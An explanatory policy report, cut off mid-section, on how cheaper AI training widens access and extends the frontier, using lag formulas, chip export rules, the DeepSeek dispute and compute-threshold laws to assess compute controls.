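# Access and Performance Effects: What Cheaper AI Training Means for Compute Controls

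## How falling training costs widen access and raise the frontier

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding text, images or other data to a large mathematical function and slightly adjusting its numbers, called parameters, after each batch to improve its outputs. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers count this arithmetic in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and use "compute" to mean both the operations and the specialised chips that perform them.

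Governments that want a say over the most capable AI models can use compute controls, for example by limiting exports of the chips used to train them or requiring companies to report very large training runs. But training a model of a given quality gets cheaper each year, so a hardware rule strict enough to stop most developers today will stop fewer of them next year. The companies that already spend the most also gain from the falling cost, and they use the savings to build models that nobody had before. Whether compute controls can still govern those few leading developers once they no longer hold back many smaller ones depends on how these two effects combine.

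### Why more compute has meant better models

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) cite an estimate that the operations used in the largest training runs have doubled about every six months since 2010. Developers pay for this growth because more compute improves their models, and because they can predict fairly well by how much. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as developers add parameters, data and compute. The review *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that a developer who knows the curve can use results at one scale to form expectations about a larger one.

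One such curve comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, who take its coefficients from earlier work:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here L is the loss and C is the number of operations used in training. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because human text is never perfectly predictable. The loss above the floor shrinks slowly as C grows, with each tenfold increase in compute removing about 30% of what remains. A run of 10^23 operations gives a loss of about 1.99, a run of 10^24 about 1.90, and a run of 10^25 about 1.84.

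Pilz and colleagues distinguish between a model's performance and its capabilities. *Performance* is something a developer can measure directly, such as loss on text the model has not seen. A *capability* is something the model can do in the world, such as solving a programming problem, and is what people buy a model for. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while capabilities may appear quite abruptly as performance rises and are harder to forecast. Pilz and colleagues also concede that chips alone do not make a good model, since training on a very large scale is a difficult engineering task that needs data and skilled people as well as money.

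Developers can also gain some performance after training by letting a model do more computation on each question. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the usual pattern as predictable improvement over a wide range, followed by diminishing returns. Running a trained model is called inference, and its costs change separately from training costs. The argument about access and the frontier starts with training.

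### Cheaper operations and better algorithms

The standard illustration of falling training costs, now a little old, uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. According to the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost $1,112.60 in 2017 and $4.59 in 2021. The report puts the fall at a factor of 223, although its two prices give a factor of about 242. On either figure, the cost fell roughly 3.9-fold a year.

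Training costs for language models have also fallen, at somewhat different speeds. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Mosaic's claim, which concerns its own product, implies a fall of a little over threefold a year. On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that the original training run for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, used 32 of Google's chips for a week and cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that scored slightly higher on a combined set of 22 tests. The training took about three hours on a single eight-chip machine and cost about $73. He puts the average fall at 2.5-fold a year over seven years.

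Two different factors explain these numbers. One is hardware price performance, the number of operations that a dollar buys. It improves as manufacturers fit more transistors on each chip and designers specialise chips for the arithmetic that training requires. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the price performance of the graphics chips used in machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is about 1.4-fold a year. Chips that work with shorter, less precise numbers added up to another factor of ten. The Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives a similar yearly rate. It found that hardware costs for a given amount of computation fall 30% a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation after a year.

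The other source is algorithmic efficiency, meaning the performance achieved with a given number of operations. Some gains come from new designs, such as the transformer, which underlies today's language models and let developers spread training across many chips at once. Others come from better training methods, such as dividing the same compute more effectively between model size and training data. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. For language models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months.

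That estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time also makes progress look smoother than it is. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) add that algorithmic gains usually arrive as separate inventions. One such invention in image recognition was the residual connection, which lets a signal skip a layer of the network. A developer who waits a year may get almost nothing in the first ten months and most of the gain in the last two.

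Besides these two sources of savings, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts the gains developers make after the main training run, as they keep finding ways to draw new abilities out of a model. It also gives a convenient unit, *effective compute*, which is the number of operations a developer uses multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. A run of 10^24 operations with algorithms three times as good as the base year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24.

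### One curve, two effects

Pilz and colleagues put the two sources together in a short chain of formulas. Let i be the money a developer invests in training compute. Hardware turns the money into a budget of operations, b:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithms turn the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(b)

Put the first formula inside the second, and performance depends on money alone:

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

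The paper calls f_c compute investment efficiency, or compute efficiency for short. Both f_h and f_a improve over time, so f_c does too, and any given investment will buy more performance next year than it does this year.

On a graph with money on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, f_c rises from left to right because more money buys more performance. When compute efficiency improves, the whole curve shifts up and to the left, and this single shift has two effects. Any given level of performance now costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect* because more developers can afford that level. Any given sum of money also buys better performance, which is the *performance effect*.

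Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had already drawn this distinction for data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz and colleagues say that many of the ideas in their paper on compute come from there. Tucker and colleagues asked whether learning methods that need less data would erode the advantage of data-rich companies. They judged the intuitive answer, that it would, only partly right. Data-poor companies could do what only data-rich ones could do before, but the large companies would also get better systems out of the same improvement and might have more to gain from them.

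They also proved that a single improvement produces both the access effect and the performance effect, and the proof applies almost unchanged to money. If f is the old curve, and after the improvement a budget of i achieves what a larger budget m(i) did before, then the new curve is f(m(i)).

- More input always means more performance, and m(i) is larger than i, so f(m(i)) is larger than f(i). That is the performance effect.
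- If m varies continuously, with no jumps, then some budget slightly smaller than i already does the work that i used to do. So the old performance is available for less. That is the access effect.

The proof holds only if the performance curve keeps rising. If the curve flattens at a ceiling, further efficiency gains no longer improve the leaders' performance, but costs keep falling for everyone else.

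Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys about 10^17 operations, and that effective compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year through hardware and 2.8-fold through algorithms, or 3.92-fold in total. On their scaling law, a $1 million run, or 10^23 operations, reaches a loss of about 1.99. A year later, the same $1 million reaches about 1.94, and a loss of 1.99 costs about $255,000. (The two losses and the $255,000 are calculated from their assumptions.) Nobody can tell from the loss alone what a drop of 0.05 allows a model to do, so the large fall in cost and small fall in loss are weak evidence that the access effect is larger than the performance effect.

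### Three developers reach the same capability

Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups to show what the two effects mean for developers with different budgets. *Large compute investors* are the leading developers, who spend heavily to push forward the frontier, the highest capability that any developer has reached so far. *Secondary actors* can make significant investments but do not try to lead, such as a large company that builds some AI into its products or a small company that develops models on a limited budget. *Compute-limited actors* are individuals, academic researchers and small collaborations.

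The paper then supposes that a model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, and that compute efficiency improves step by step.

At time 0 nobody can train a model with Capability X. By time 1 training costs have fallen enough for the large compute investor to train one. The performance effect has also improved the models that the secondary actor and the individual can train, but these still fall short of X. The secondary actor can train a model with Capability X at time 2, and even the individual can afford to at time 3. By then the two richer developers can train models well beyond X.

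A follower can therefore reach Capability X without getting any closer to the leader in developing new capabilities. Heim and Pilz illustrate this in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for general readers. By the time the follower reaches dangerous Capability X, the leader has already reached Y, which is even more dangerous. They use the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its reproduction by many others with fewer resources, and they expect this period to be short.

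Pilz and colleagues use GPT-4 as their real-world example of a leader reaching new capabilities first. It was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it showed abilities in mathematics and coding that earlier models had not. They also name an exception, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It took only about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and specialised biological tools like it might help someone make a weapon. The pattern of capabilities reaching richer developers before poorer ones therefore applies to capabilities that depend on high-performance general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues think most dangerous capabilities will first appear in such models, but that prediction could be wrong.

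The sequence also depends on three assumptions, which the authors state openly and adopt for simplicity:

1. Each developer's budget stays the same over time.
2. All developers have equal access to improvements in compute efficiency.
3. Each developer has only the capabilities of models it has trained itself.

None of these assumptions is true. The first two make the leaders' lead look smaller than it is, because the leaders have raised their budgets much faster than anyone else and keep some of their best algorithms to themselves. The third makes the lead look larger than it is. After Meta published the parameters of its model Llama 2 in 2023, people who could never have paid for the training could run and modify the model on their own hardware. A developer may also sell access to a model it keeps on its own servers, or a thief may copy the parameters. In all these cases the capability spreads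 without cheaper training, and how long that takes depends more on a company's decisions and security than on the price of chips.

### How long the followers take when budgets stay constant

Under the three assumptions the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its arrival among some other group, has a simple formula. Suppose that compute efficiency grows g-fold each year, in the sense that after t years a dollar does the work that g^t dollars did at the start. Suppose too that Capability X would have cost K dollars at the start. A leader with budget A reaches X when g^t × A = K. A follower with a smaller budget B reaches it when g^t × B = K. Solve each equation for t and subtract, and K cancels:

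lag = ln(A / B) / ln(g)

The follower's delay in reaching Capability X depends only on the ratio between the two budgets and the yearly growth in efficiency. The difficulty of the capability does not affect the delay, and neither does the shape of the curve that links compute to performance. Diminishing returns shrink the leader's performance advantage, but they do not bring the follower to Capability X any sooner.

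The illustrative calculation below uses the value of 3.92 that follows from Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates, and considers three developers who spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on a training run. Its results are not published estimates.

| Budget for a run | Leader's budget as a multiple | Arrival at Capability X | Leader's $1 billion by then does the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
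| $1 billion | 1 | year 0 | $1 billion |
| $100 million | 10 | after about 1.7 years | $10 billion |
| $1 million | 1,000 | after about 5.1 years | $1 trillion |

Each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 1.7 years to the delay, and each doubling adds about half a year. At this rate, a hobbyist with $1,000 would reach Capability X about ten years after the leader. The last column shows the performance effect. By the time the second developer reaches Capability X, the leader has ten times the effective compute that X requires.

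*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for running an AI system rather than training one. If costs fall fourfold each year, a task that takes $1 billion of compute today would take about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

The first source of uncertainty in these figures is the value of g. If the hardware factor stays at 1.4 and the halving time for algorithms ranges over its full confidence interval, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, the $100 million developer arrives between about 1.1 and 2.5 years after the leader, and the $1 million developer between about 3.2 and 7.5 years after. Newer estimates than those Gundlach and colleagues used are somewhat higher, up to sixfold a year for training algorithms alone, and a higher g means a shorter wait.

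A deeper worry about the bottom row is that a small run with excellent algorithms may not be equivalent to a huge run with poor ones. A developer with $1 million who waits five years gets the same effective compute as the leader had, but most of it comes from better algorithms, and the run uses far fewer operations than the leader's did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns against assuming the two are equivalent, because compute and algorithms work together in training, and estimates of the effect of adding a little more of either cannot simply be extrapolated over many orders of magnitude. The estimate of 1.7 years for a tenfold gap is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of 5.1 years for a thousandfold one.

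The formula also separates the contributions of hardware and algorithms. If only hardware improved, g would be 1.4, and the two followers would need about 7 and 21 years. In logarithms, which is how g enters the formula, algorithms account for about three quarters of the speed with which followers arrive. That share matters for any attempt to slow followers through hardware.

### What compute controls act on

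Compute controls regulate AI through computing hardware. They include limits on the export of advanced chips, duties to report or license large training runs, and monitoring of large clusters, the groups of linked chips used for these runs. Algorithms and data matter too, but people can copy them easily and without leaving much trace. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that very few companies know how to make, so a government can count them, track their sale and deny them to a buyer. A cluster of many thousands of chips is also hard to hide because it needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. Pilz and colleagues judge that a large share of all AI compute probably sits with a few cloud providers, who could check their customers' identities, look out for suspicious activity and shut down a harmful model. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a developer can run,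 so controls can affect the use of models as well as their training. Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing large clusters may be effective if the worst risks come from the most capable models and if capability follows from the amount of training compute.

In the model, a chip export limit worsens f_h for the developers it targets, because they pay more for each operation or cannot get enough of them. With g at 3.92, the formula implies that doubling a developer's price per operation delays it by about half a year, the same delay as halving its budget. The limit does not directly affect f_a. Better algorithms reach the targeted developers as fast as they reach anyone else, as long as the second assumption holds.

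The access effect makes monitoring harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors who want to detect every attempt to train a model of that quality must monitor smaller and smaller clusters over time, or monitor a very wide range of clusters from the beginning. Inspectors who care only about the newest capabilities have an easier task, as long as the first developers to reach those capabilities keep using the largest clusters.

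## The case that compute controls still reach the leading developers

Inspectors have an easier task if they care only about the newest capabilities, and Pilz and colleagues rest their case for compute controls on this. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The developers with the largest budgets keep reaching new levels of performance first.
2. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, come with higher performance just as useful ones do, so the leaders will usually have those first too.
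3. The leading developers train on very large clusters, which are few in number and hard to hide.
4. A government that oversees the largest clusters therefore oversees the models that carry the most severe risks.

Pilz and colleagues claim only that overseeing the leading developers works "at least for a time". If a model with Capability X can help someone kill a great many people, so can a similar model trained later by a company with a hundredth of the leader's budget, even if the leaders have since developed something more dangerous. A government watching only the largest clusters would miss that later model. Overseeing the leaders therefore gives a government some control over X for about as long as smaller developers take to catch up. After that, it gives control only over whatever capabilities the leaders have discovered since.

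Even if the leading developers are the first to have a capability, the government may not find out about it before others do. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may miss a dangerous capability if they do not test rigorously, and that some capabilities may be discovered only after many people, including malicious ones, have the model. A government that counts chips learns that somebody has trained a large model, but not what the model can do. Heim and Pilz therefore want governments to require developers who train models at large scale to test for dangerous capabilities, report worrying results, consider those results when deciding on a release, and protect the model from theft.

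Finding the large training runs is the easier part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close each is to working. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show which chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were linked. Researchers have built classifiers that use signals such as power draw and network traffic to tell AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy, but only in settings where nobody was trying to hide. A developer can also split its work among several cloud companies or use its own building, where no cloud company keeps records.

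Leading developers are easier to find than others because they use far more power. Ansari reports that BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips draws about 70 megawatts before cooling, nearly 500 times as much. An electricity company would immediately notice demand on that scale but might overlook a training run like BLOOM's.

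### How growing budgets lengthen the lag

So far the formula for the lag has assumed that each developer's budget stays the same. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in their paper. Suppose the leader's spending grows g_i-fold each year while the follower's stays at B. After s years the leader spends A × g_i^s, so a capability that the leader reaches in year s takes this long to reach the follower:

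lag(s) = [ln(A / B) + s × ln(g_i)] / ln(g)

The lag grows by ln(g_i) / ln(g) years each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate g_i by dividing the fivefold annual growth in the compute of the largest runs by the 1.4-fold improvement in hardware, which gives 3.57. With g at 3.92, the lag grows by about 0.93 years each year.

Suppose again that a leader spends $1 billion on a training run today and a follower spends $100 million and never raises that amount. The follower is about 1.7 years behind now and will be about 4.5 years behind in three years.

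The result depends heavily on how fast the leaders' spending grows, and the available figures differ a good deal. The last column below is calculated from each figure, with g at 3.92.

| Growth in the leader's spending | Where the figure comes from | Yearly increase in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold a year | An estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues that leaders double their training spending every two years | about 0.25 years |
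| 2.8-fold a year | OpenAI's reported costs: $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 | about 0.75 years |
| 3.57-fold a year | Gundlach and colleagues | about 0.93 years |

The lag grows in all three cases, but the highest rate cannot last long. At 3.57-fold a year, a $1 billion run becomes a $580 billion run after five years, and Pilz and colleagues accept that leaders can sustain exponential growth only for a limited time. When the leader's spending levels off, the lag stays constant until the follower starts to spend more. If both raise their budgets, the change in the lag depends only on the difference between their growth rates.

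Diminishing returns may still narrow the gap in quality between the leading developers' models and everyone else's, but a government that wants to see new capabilities early cares more about how many years ahead the leading developers are. On these numbers, the companies it most needs to watch are extending that lead, and they need larger and more conspicuous clusters to do it.

### Four aims that governments pursue with compute controls

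Arguments about whether compute controls "work" often conflate largely unrelated aims. A government may want to see new capabilities early so it can prepare, to be able to halt a training run that looks dangerous, or to limit how many copies of a model a company can run. Or it may want to deny someone a capability that already exists elsewhere, which is the main purpose of chip export limits. Falling training costs affect these aims very differently.

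| Aim | Leading developers | Following developers | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sight of new capabilities | Survives, as long as new capabilities need the largest runs | Matters less, since the leaders usually got there first | Fails |
| Power to halt a training run | Survives where a government can reach the cluster | Survives until the run fits on an ordinary cluster | Fails |
| Limits on the scale of deployment | Survives | Mostly survives, because running many copies takes many chips | Hardly needed, since they have few chips |
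| Denial of a known capability | Does not apply, since they already have it | Delay only | Delay only, and cost does more than controls to cause it |

The power to halt a run is weaker than it looks in the table, because halting the leaders does not halt anyone else. If every developer with a budget of $1 billion stopped at today's frontier and efficiency kept growing 3.92-fold a year, a developer with $100 million would reach that frontier in about 1.7 years. Efficiency might grow more slowly without the leaders' research, but it would not stop growing. Pilz and colleagues conclude that a pause probably works only while few developers have the dangerous capability. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they doubt that even this would give full control.

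Limits on deployment last longer than most because a company needs many chips to serve millions of users, however cheaply it trained its model. Running a model of a given quality also gets cheaper, so a fixed number of chips supports more copies each year. But a small group that has trained or obtained a dangerous model still cannot run it at the scale of a large company, and scale matters a lot for some kinds of harm, such as flooding a network with automated attacks.

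### How much delay a hardware limit buys

Falling costs do the most damage to denial, and the lag formula can be used to quantify the effect. If an export limit cuts a rival's compute to a tenth of what it would have been and nothing else changes, the rival reaches each capability ln(10) / ln(g) years later.

- At g = 3.92, the delay is about 1.7 years.
- At g = 8.4, which combines the same hardware trend with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, it is about 1.1 years.
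- At g = 84, a hypothetical rate ten times higher again, it is about half a year.

Nobody has measured a rate like 84, but Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models will speed up research on chips and algorithms. A government that relies on hardware limits should know how quickly the delay would shrink if that happened.

These figures are for a rival whose budget is otherwise flat. A rival that raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, as fast as the leaders, makes up a tenfold cut in about 0.9 years instead of 1.7. But the calculation treats the limit as a price rise, which a rival can overcome by spending more. A limit that held a rival to a fixed stock of chips would be harsher, because the rival could gain only from better algorithms. With algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year, it would need about 2.2 years to make up the tenfold cut, and it would fall further behind every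 year in which it would otherwise have bought more chips. Actual export limits lie between a price rise and a fixed stock.

A delay of a year or two may help a lot or very little, depending on how a government uses it. But a hardware limit is unlikely to keep a determined, well-funded rival from a known capability permanently.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

In January 2025 many people concluded that export controls had already failed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a strong language model, V3, the month before, and then released R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run for V3 used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. American companies were spending many times as much. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly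 $600 billion of its market value as investors wondered whether anyone would still need so many chips.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, still count R1 as evidence against the controls. They cite it and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as proof that Chinese firms can train state-of-the-art models on chips that comply with the export rules.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report excludes earlier research and trial runs from its $5.6 million figure, so the full cost of building V3 from scratch was higher. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed with slower links between chips to comply with the American rules of October 2022. The United States closed that gap a year later. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips that the first version of the rules allowed, but it is poor evidence about the stricter version.

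Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of DeepSeek's American competitors, replied at the end of the month in an essay called *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He took the normal fall in training costs to be about fourfold a year, close to the 3.92 used here. DeepSeek had matched models that were most of a year old, and V3 was somewhat weaker than the best of them, so he reckoned that a cost about eight times lower than that of the American models would have been on trend. He then argued for the performance effect. When training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings, and usually more, on training a better model, because a more intelligent model is worth so much. Efficiency gains therefore make chips more valuable, and he concluded that export controls mattered more than before. The models he worried about most would need millions of chips, and he thought that controls could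 keep millions of chips out of China even if thousands got through.

Amodei's company gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but his reasoning about costs does not depend on trusting him, because it follows from trends that other people measured. DeepSeek did what the model of Pilz and colleagues predicts for a capable follower. It reached a known capability at a much lower cost than the first developers had, while those developers were already working on the next one. The controls did not prevent this, but V3 provides little evidence about how long a delay they can cause.

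### Chip exports to China in late 2026

Amodei's argument depends on controls that keep large numbers of chips out of China, and American policy has not been steady enough to test it. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that followed in January 2026. Officials would review each application instead of presuming a refusal, a third party in the United States would test the chips, and Nvidia could sell China no more than half the quantity it sold to American customers.

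The US administration approved many chips for Chinese companies, but few arrived at first. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* gives a congressional committee's figure of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved between December 2025 and May 2026.

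The Chinese government was also holding chips back to push its companies towards domestic processors. According to Financial Express, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. That is far fewer than 900,000, but it is plenty for a company following the leading developers. At their full rated speed, 10,000 H200s perform 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training, in about twelve days. Chips run well below their rated speed in real training, so the same work would take perhaps a month.

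Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of that chip family there in the previous quarter.

In the same week the American government restricted another route, the renting of chips in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a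 large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also extends licensing to sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the agency sees a risk that chips will be diverted. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that would also have controlled the export of some trained models.

The new rule sets the threshold for "a large amount" at a total processing performance of 12 million. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, 12 million corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 760 H200s. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold for clusters that Ansari gives as 10^20 operations a second, more than a hundred times higher. A government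 can monitor the leading developers by watching only the largest clusters. To deny a known capability to followers, it has to control clusters of a few hundred chips, and smaller ones each year as training gets cheaper.

Officials and legislators disagree about whether the limits now go far enough. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary as saying, after the new rule, that the proper restrictions were in place. Members of Congress have proposed several stricter laws, including one that would require location tracking in advanced chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece from early December, reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, had just conceded under oath that some of its chips had been diverted to China.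 It also presents the best opposing argument, that keeping Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market in which to improve.

The limits also cover which generation of chip a Chinese company may buy. Nvidia pushed for permission to sell its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in China, but the Trump administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times. Hardware improves about 1.4-fold a year, so chips two or three years old give 2 to 2.7 times fewer operations per dollar. At g = 3.92, the formula implies that this sets a Chinese developer back by only about six to nine months, provided it can buy as many of the older chips as it wants. Limiting the number of chips would matter much more than limiting their generation.

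### Laws written for large developers

Export limits target developers behind the frontier. A separate group of laws puts duties on the companies at the frontier, an approach closer to the reasoning of Pilz and colleagues.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and the model's developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Ansari notes that this threshold is fixed while the compute used in frontier runs keeps growing, and that some researchers want to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly.

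The set of models that a fixed threshold covers changes for two reasons. First, operations get cheaper, so developers with less money can cross the threshold. At Gundlach and colleagues' price of 10^17 operations per dollar, a run of 10^25 operations costs $100 million, and five years of 1.4-fold annual improvement would cut this to about $19 million. Second, algorithms improve, so a year later developers can match a model trained exactly at the threshold with only about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, and the new model is not subject to the duties. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training DeepSeek's V3 took around 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold. For the aim of watching the frontier, better algorithms do no harm, because frontier models are still far above the threshold. Cheaper operations are a nuisance, since regulators have to deal with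 more and more companies that are nowhere near the frontier.

California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, combines compute and revenue thresholds. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, on those with yearly revenue over $500 million. New York's legislature first based its RAISE Act on how much a developer had spent on compute, and later changed it to follow California's revenue test. Falling training costs do not raise a company's revenue, so a revenue test still singles out the big companies when compute thresholds alone would catch many others. But it misses developers that have billions from investors or a government and sell little. A new company of that kind could train at the frontier for a year or two before it had many customers.

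All of these laws depend on honest reporting. Ansari found that the European, American and British approaches rely on compute figures provided by developers, and that no government can check them independently. Chips that count their own operations could help, but he cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. For now, a government can be fairly sure that a very large cluster exists, but it has to take the owner's word for much of what runs on it.

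### Dangerous models that need little compute

The most direct objection to this argument is that a model can be dangerous without being large. Pilz and colleagues accept the objection and give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that took about 10^20 operations to train. At 10^17 operations per dollar, that compute costs about $1,000. A cluster exactly at the threshold in the American rule of November 2026 could do that much arithmetic in a little over two minutes, and no government can run a licensing system that catches training runs this small.

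Biden's executive order tried to deal with this by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26, but AlphaFold's training compute was still a thousand times below it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

This shows that the case for overseeing large clusters covers little beyond general-purpose models, and Pilz and colleagues offer no measurement to support their forecast that most dangerous capabilities will appear first in those models. For biological tools, they look to controls on other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

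AlphaFold gives some reason to watch the leading developers even when a model needs little compute. It came from Google DeepMind, which was already among the largest developers, and it took considerable skill and effort, which leading companies have in abundance. Rules that apply to a whole company, as California's do, could in principle cover small, dangerous models as well as large ones if legislators wrote them that way, whereas rules that apply to clusters could not cover the small ones.

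### Whether compute is a poor stand-in for danger

Gupta and Reddie go further and argue that compute is the wrong thing to measure. They call the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it the "LLM Mirage". Their best evidence comes from military applications that require nowhere near frontier compute. The Ukrainian military uses models with a few million parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Someone in China has assembled a set of images for training a program to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships.

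Pilz and colleagues argue for watching the leading developers because they may be the first to build a system that can do something no system could do before. Compute controls do nothing about weapons like those in the Ukrainian example, but that does not weaken this argument. Those weapons rely on programs that recognise objects in pictures, an old and well-understood capability, and nobody needs to watch the largest clusters to learn that it exists.

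Gupta and Reddie would replace compute thresholds with tests of what a system can do, updated as threats change. These tests would measure danger better, and Pilz and colleagues also want them. But nobody can test every model, so somebody has to decide which ones to test. Training compute is an easy way to make the first selection, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before the run begins. The threshold would only select models for testing, and the tests would determine whether they are dangerous. A government that relies on the threshold alone will still miss small, specialised models.

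Their political criticism is harder to answer. They argue that because Washington never settled what harm its compute rules were meant to prevent, the rules were easy to bargain away when commercial interests pushed the other way, citing the December 2025 H200 decision as an example. The November 2026 tightening does not refute them, since a government that can reverse itself twice in a year can do so again. They also warn that oversight built around large companies' hardware gives those companies a lot of influence over what regulators look at. If a government relies on a few leading developers for early information about new capabilities, its rules will be only as good as its ability to check what they tell it.

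## The case that smaller developers catch up

The case for watching the leading developers assumes that they keep finding capabilities nobody else has yet. They would stop finding them if better models were no longer possible or useful.

### Performance ceilings

Pilz and colleagues discuss the possibility that smaller developers catch up, using the example of software that reads handwritten digits. Such software passed 99% accuracy on the standard test in the early 2000s. A company that spent a billion dollars on a digit reader today could improve accuracy by less than one percentage point, and a student with a laptop can train one that is nearly as good. For this task, the performance effect is over and the access effect is about as large as it can get.

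A ceiling of this kind can be technical or practical. At a technical ceiling, the model has learned everything it can about the task from its training data. Pilz and colleagues cite a study that found such a limit only in a toy experiment and suggested that most applications were still far from it. At a practical ceiling, performance keeps rising but nobody benefits. For example, a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rare words better.

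Leading developers may keep their customers even after their models stop being better, because people already use products built on those models or because the developers' size lets them charge less. This commercial advantage does not help a government that monitors their clusters to learn which capabilities are coming, because near a performance ceiling many smaller clusters can produce roughly equivalent models.

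### Catching up without a ceiling

Reading digits is a narrow task with a ceiling on performance, but language models have no obvious ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues make a stronger argument that relies only on diminishing returns. They presented it in 2025 as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, so it has had less scrutiny than a full conference paper would.

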